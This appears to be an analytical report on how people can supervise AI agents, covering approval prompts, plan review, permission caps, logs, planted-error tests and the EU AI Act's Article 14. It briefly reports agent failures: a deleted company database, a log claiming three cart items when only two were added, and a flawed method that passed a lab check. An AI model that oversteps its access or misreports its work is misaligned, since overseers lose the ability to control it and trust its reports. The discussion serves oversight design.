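Users rarely know how often their agent does something harmful. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing them how well a model does on each type of task. But the scores are based on which chatbot answers people prefer, so they don't measure how often an agent does harm. Nobody has yet tested the cues on users.

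### What the sum leaves out

An average is a good guide for someone who can absorb the bad cases. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a company whose agents take a million actions a year can expect about 1,000 harmful ones and budget for them. But someone who loses her savings in one payment isn't helped by the 999 that went well. And money can't undo some losses, such as a secret sent to the wrong person.

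The sum also depends on whose losses it includes. Counting other people's losses as well as the user's makes the sum more complete, but the result can still be unfair to them, because small savings for thousands of users can outweigh a serious harm to one person who got nothing from the arrangement and never agreed to it.

Finally, it can matter that a person made the decision, even if she makes no fewer mistakes than the agent. Someone who loses a job or a benefit can reasonably want the decision to come from a person who could have listened and decided otherwise. This is a reason for people to make such decisions themselves, which they don't do if they click "approve" without considering the case.

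### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the most restrictive of the main positions in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort AI systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can write and run new code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

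"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and favors agents that leave people some control. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

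Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, not accident rates. They also accept that agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy increases, so their claim about benefits must depend on the last increase in autonomy, from a multi-step agent to a fully autonomous one.

But writing new code is a poor sign of danger. Coding agents do it all day, often in a sealed environment where they can do little harm, while an agent with a bank password could empty the account without writing any code. The more convincing part of the position is that people should be able to set limits an agent can't remove. This doesn't settle how to supervise agents that stay within those limits.

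### Approval for consequential steps

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, and to take low-stakes actions without asking. They warn that frequent requests cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding properly to warnings. Asking only about consequential actions should leave people more attention for each one.

Someone has to decide which steps are consequential, and users might not do so on their own. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students carry out 16 tasks on a website, such as viewing posts, creating accounts and deleting users. Fifty of the students had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them. The researchers found no significant link between the type of operation and whether students delegated it, and so no clear sign that students kept deletions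 for themselves. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant.

The students might be more careful with their own files, since the site existed only for the experiment and they lost nothing if the wrong thing was deleted. Still, the result is a reason for products to require confirmation for destructive actions by default, not only when users ask for it.

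### Reviewing plans instead of steps

A third position is that an automated check should handle individual actions while people review plans and exceptions. Anthropic's auto mode comes close to this. The arithmetic supports this approach for dangerous commands, but an automated check can't account for preferences that the user never stated, so the approach depends largely on how well people review plans.

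*Plan-Then-Execute* tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running GPT-3.5, an old model, first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit the plan, one could correct each action as the agent worked, and one could do both. Everyone did the same six tasks. The first three came with flawed plans and the last three with correct ones. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result:

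| Task | Agent alone | User edits the plan | User supervises the actions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

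The differences between the averages could easily be due to chance, but some of the individual tasks are informative. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always left one out. Only people who could edit the plan ever got both. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people's edits made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who supervised its actions could correct the choice.

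Participants were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. At least 80% of these participants trusted the currency plan, which never worked as written. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the agent still repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time.

Even among tasks with a top-rated plan, about a third went wrong, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but their plans are also likely to look more convincing.

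Reviewing plans may still be useful, because participants in the study were checking made-up tasks against a written description, whereas a traveller reading her own plan may notice that it has her flying out on her daughter's birthday. But these results do suggest that a product should ask her about particular choices, such as the date or the refund terms, instead of asking whether the whole plan looks right. Editing plans also increased mental effort and frustration, so a general request for approval burdens users even when it does no good.

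### Oversight as a shared job

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a human in the loop is not enough to make an agent safe. They still think people will always need to oversee agents, but they want the companies that build and deploy agents to make this possible. In their account, effective oversight has four components:

| Component | What the overseer needs | In the flight example |
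| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | She knows it sometimes relies on old calendar entries |
| Observation | A view of its steps and assumptions that she can interpret | She can see which entry it used |
| Control | Ways to direct it and limit what it may do | She can cap the fare and restrict who gets email |
| Intervention | The ability to stop or correct it in time | She can cancel before it pays |

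Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think builders focus on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

They also describe three practices, with examples from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own research tasks. The first is post-hoc auditing, or reviewing an agent's work after it has finished. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check, and researchers found the problem only by examining the agent's method.

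Real-time monitoring means watching for problems while the agent works. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few useful signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. For example, a researcher tracking the legs of a walking fly could check a simple graph to see whether the left and right legs alternate, as they should. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Such signs don't catch every error, however, and the graph could still look normal if the agent mislabelled the data by one video frame.

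Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to tell the agent. It had to guess the method when instructions were very short, and did slightly worse. Writing very detailed instructions meant the scientists did much of the thinking themselves, and Passi and Singh point out that spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

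Passi and Singh recommend that deployers name the people who can halt an agent or revoke its access, and give them enough time and training to do so. They also want deployers to insist on access to the relevant logs before adopting a product. Their fieldwork is good evidence of why oversight is hard, but it doesn't test whether these recommendations would reduce failures.

### What Article 14 requires

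Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

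Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains, as well as some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but it would not cover the traveller's agent, even though that agent can spend her money, or most coding agents, even if they can delete a company's database.

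These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The EU separated the amendment from a wider package of changes to its digital laws so that it would take effect before the August date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It came into force on 27 July, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

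Article 14 touches on all four of Passi and Singh's components, so it requires much more than an "approve" button. But it requires systems to make oversight possible without specifying how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company could satisfy its wording with a well-informed overseer who still misses most mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on how oversight wears people down, object that governance rules barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision. For example, overseers are expected to be aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

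### Limits on authority

Limits on what an agent can do are attractive because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Tomašev and colleagues propose several rules for granting authority, in a framework that has not been tested. An agent can have standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but in high-stakes work it should get access only when a task requires it and lose that access when the task ends. Permissions should also specify which operations are allowed, such as reading certain rows of a database but not changing them. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the access that part needs. For example, the traveller's agent could give a booking agent a card number that works once, for one airline, up to $150.

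A cap on an agent's losses can do more than an approval prompt. If the agent can lose at most $150, and one action in 1,000 is still harmful, a prompt that catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves only about 2 cents per action on average, so the user can sensibly do without it. The cap has to apply to total losses, or the agent could make the same $150 mistake ten times.

Making an agent's actions reversible can also limit the harm from its mistakes. If a company can restore a deleted database within 48 hours, it loses some time after a mistaken deletion instead of its records. Delaying an action helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends, and some actions can't wait. An email service could hold messages for ten minutes, but a shopper who waited that long to book a flight might lose a cheap fare.

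The PocketOS case supports both remedies, since either a narrower token or a delay would probably have prevented the loss. But no study seems to have compared accident rates with and without these remedies. Their main drawback is that they also block useful work, and users who find them too strict may switch them off.

### Rules for verification

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that nobody should delegate a task unless there is a precise way to verify the result. If a result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the delegator should divide the task until each part can be checked. They call this "contract-first decomposition". For example, "organise my trip" is too subjective to verify, so the delegator could divide it into tasks such as "find a flight that lands before 9 a.m. on Monday, costs under $150 and allows a refund".

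The rule works well when the user can state what she wants, but less well for something like a letter of condolence, which can meet every written requirement and still be wrong. The parts of a divided task also may not fit together, and a flawed part can pass its check, as happened with the silent flaws in the planted-flaw experiment.

When agents delegate to other agents, each would have to verify the work it handed on and answer for it to whoever gave it the task. At certain points in a long chain, which Tomašev and colleagues call "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. Since an agent has no money, in practice the company behind it would have to accept the liability. That could give the company a good reason to have its agent stop and ask when a purchase looked doubtful.

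Thorough verification costs money, and agents that skip it could be cheaper and faster. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data, so that poorer users don't end up with the least reliable agents.

### Logs

Complete logs are often too long for supervisors to use. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

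Logs can also be wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Logs are more useful after something has gone wrong, when an investigator knows what to look for and has time to read them. They can also help third parties who were harmed find out who ran the agent. For both purposes, the surrounding software should write the logs, not the agent itself.

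### Friction and planted errors

Some designs deliberately slow people down so that they think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) list several. A user might record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. They cite earlier research in which such methods reduced over-reliance, but users tended to dislike them.

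Most of that research concerned AI that gives advice, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to someone approving hundreds of actions a day. A person who thinks carefully about a question the first time may give a standard answer by the twentieth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding friction only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That is sensible if the system can recognise those cases, but the task Crane's agent was doing looked routine.

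Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. Unlike the other remedies, this measures the catch rate required for the cost-benefit test. A company that learns its reviewers catch 5% of planted errors can no longer treat their approval as a serious safeguard. Showing reviewers what they missed might also help them improve.

Planting errors to test reviewers has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish people for a badly designed job. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, which is easier to arrange for a fake command than for a patient's prescription.

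### Training, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work. In the planted-command experiment, testers' catch rate fell to 5%. If fatigue caused the decline, breaks might bring the rate back to about 17%, but testers would still miss about five in six commands.

Training could raise the share of errors that supervisors catch at first. Teaching them about the work itself seems more promising than only warning them about bias, since skilled programmers found more of the planted flaws. Regular practice without AI may also slow the loss of skill, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do more efficiently. Nobody has yet shown that such practice keeps supervisors' catch rate up.

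Who supervises may matter just as much. Mitchell and colleagues would not assign supervision to people who benefit when an action is approved, and would remove targets that reward fast approval. A manager whose bonus depends on closing claims should not be the only person checking an agent that closes them. Private users can't separate these roles, because the person who wants the cheap flight also approves the booking.

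### Matching supervision to the action

A reasonable policy would save human attention for actions where a person can contribute something that a limit or an automated check can't. It might look like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to undo and affects only the user | Searching for fares, drafting an email | No approval; a record she can consult |
| Costs money, within a total she can afford to lose | Buying a refundable ticket | A spending cap and an automated check of the payee and amount |
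| Hard to undo, or reaches other people | Buying a non-refundable ticket, emailing a client | She sees the final version, including the terms or recipients, before it goes ahead |
| Decides something important about another person | Rejecting a job applicant | The agent gathers information and a qualified person decides, with time to disagree |
| Could cause a loss nobody could repair | Deleting a company's live data and its backups | The agent has no permission to do it |

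The third row is the hardest to apply, because sending email is one of the main things people want agents to do. Reviewing every message works for someone who sends five a day, but someone who sends 200 will soon stop reading them. She could instead approve a standard reply and a list of recipients once, then review only messages that differ from that reply or go to anyone else. Her agent could then tell 50 customers that the office is closed on Friday without further review, but would have to show her its answer to a customer who is threatening to sue.
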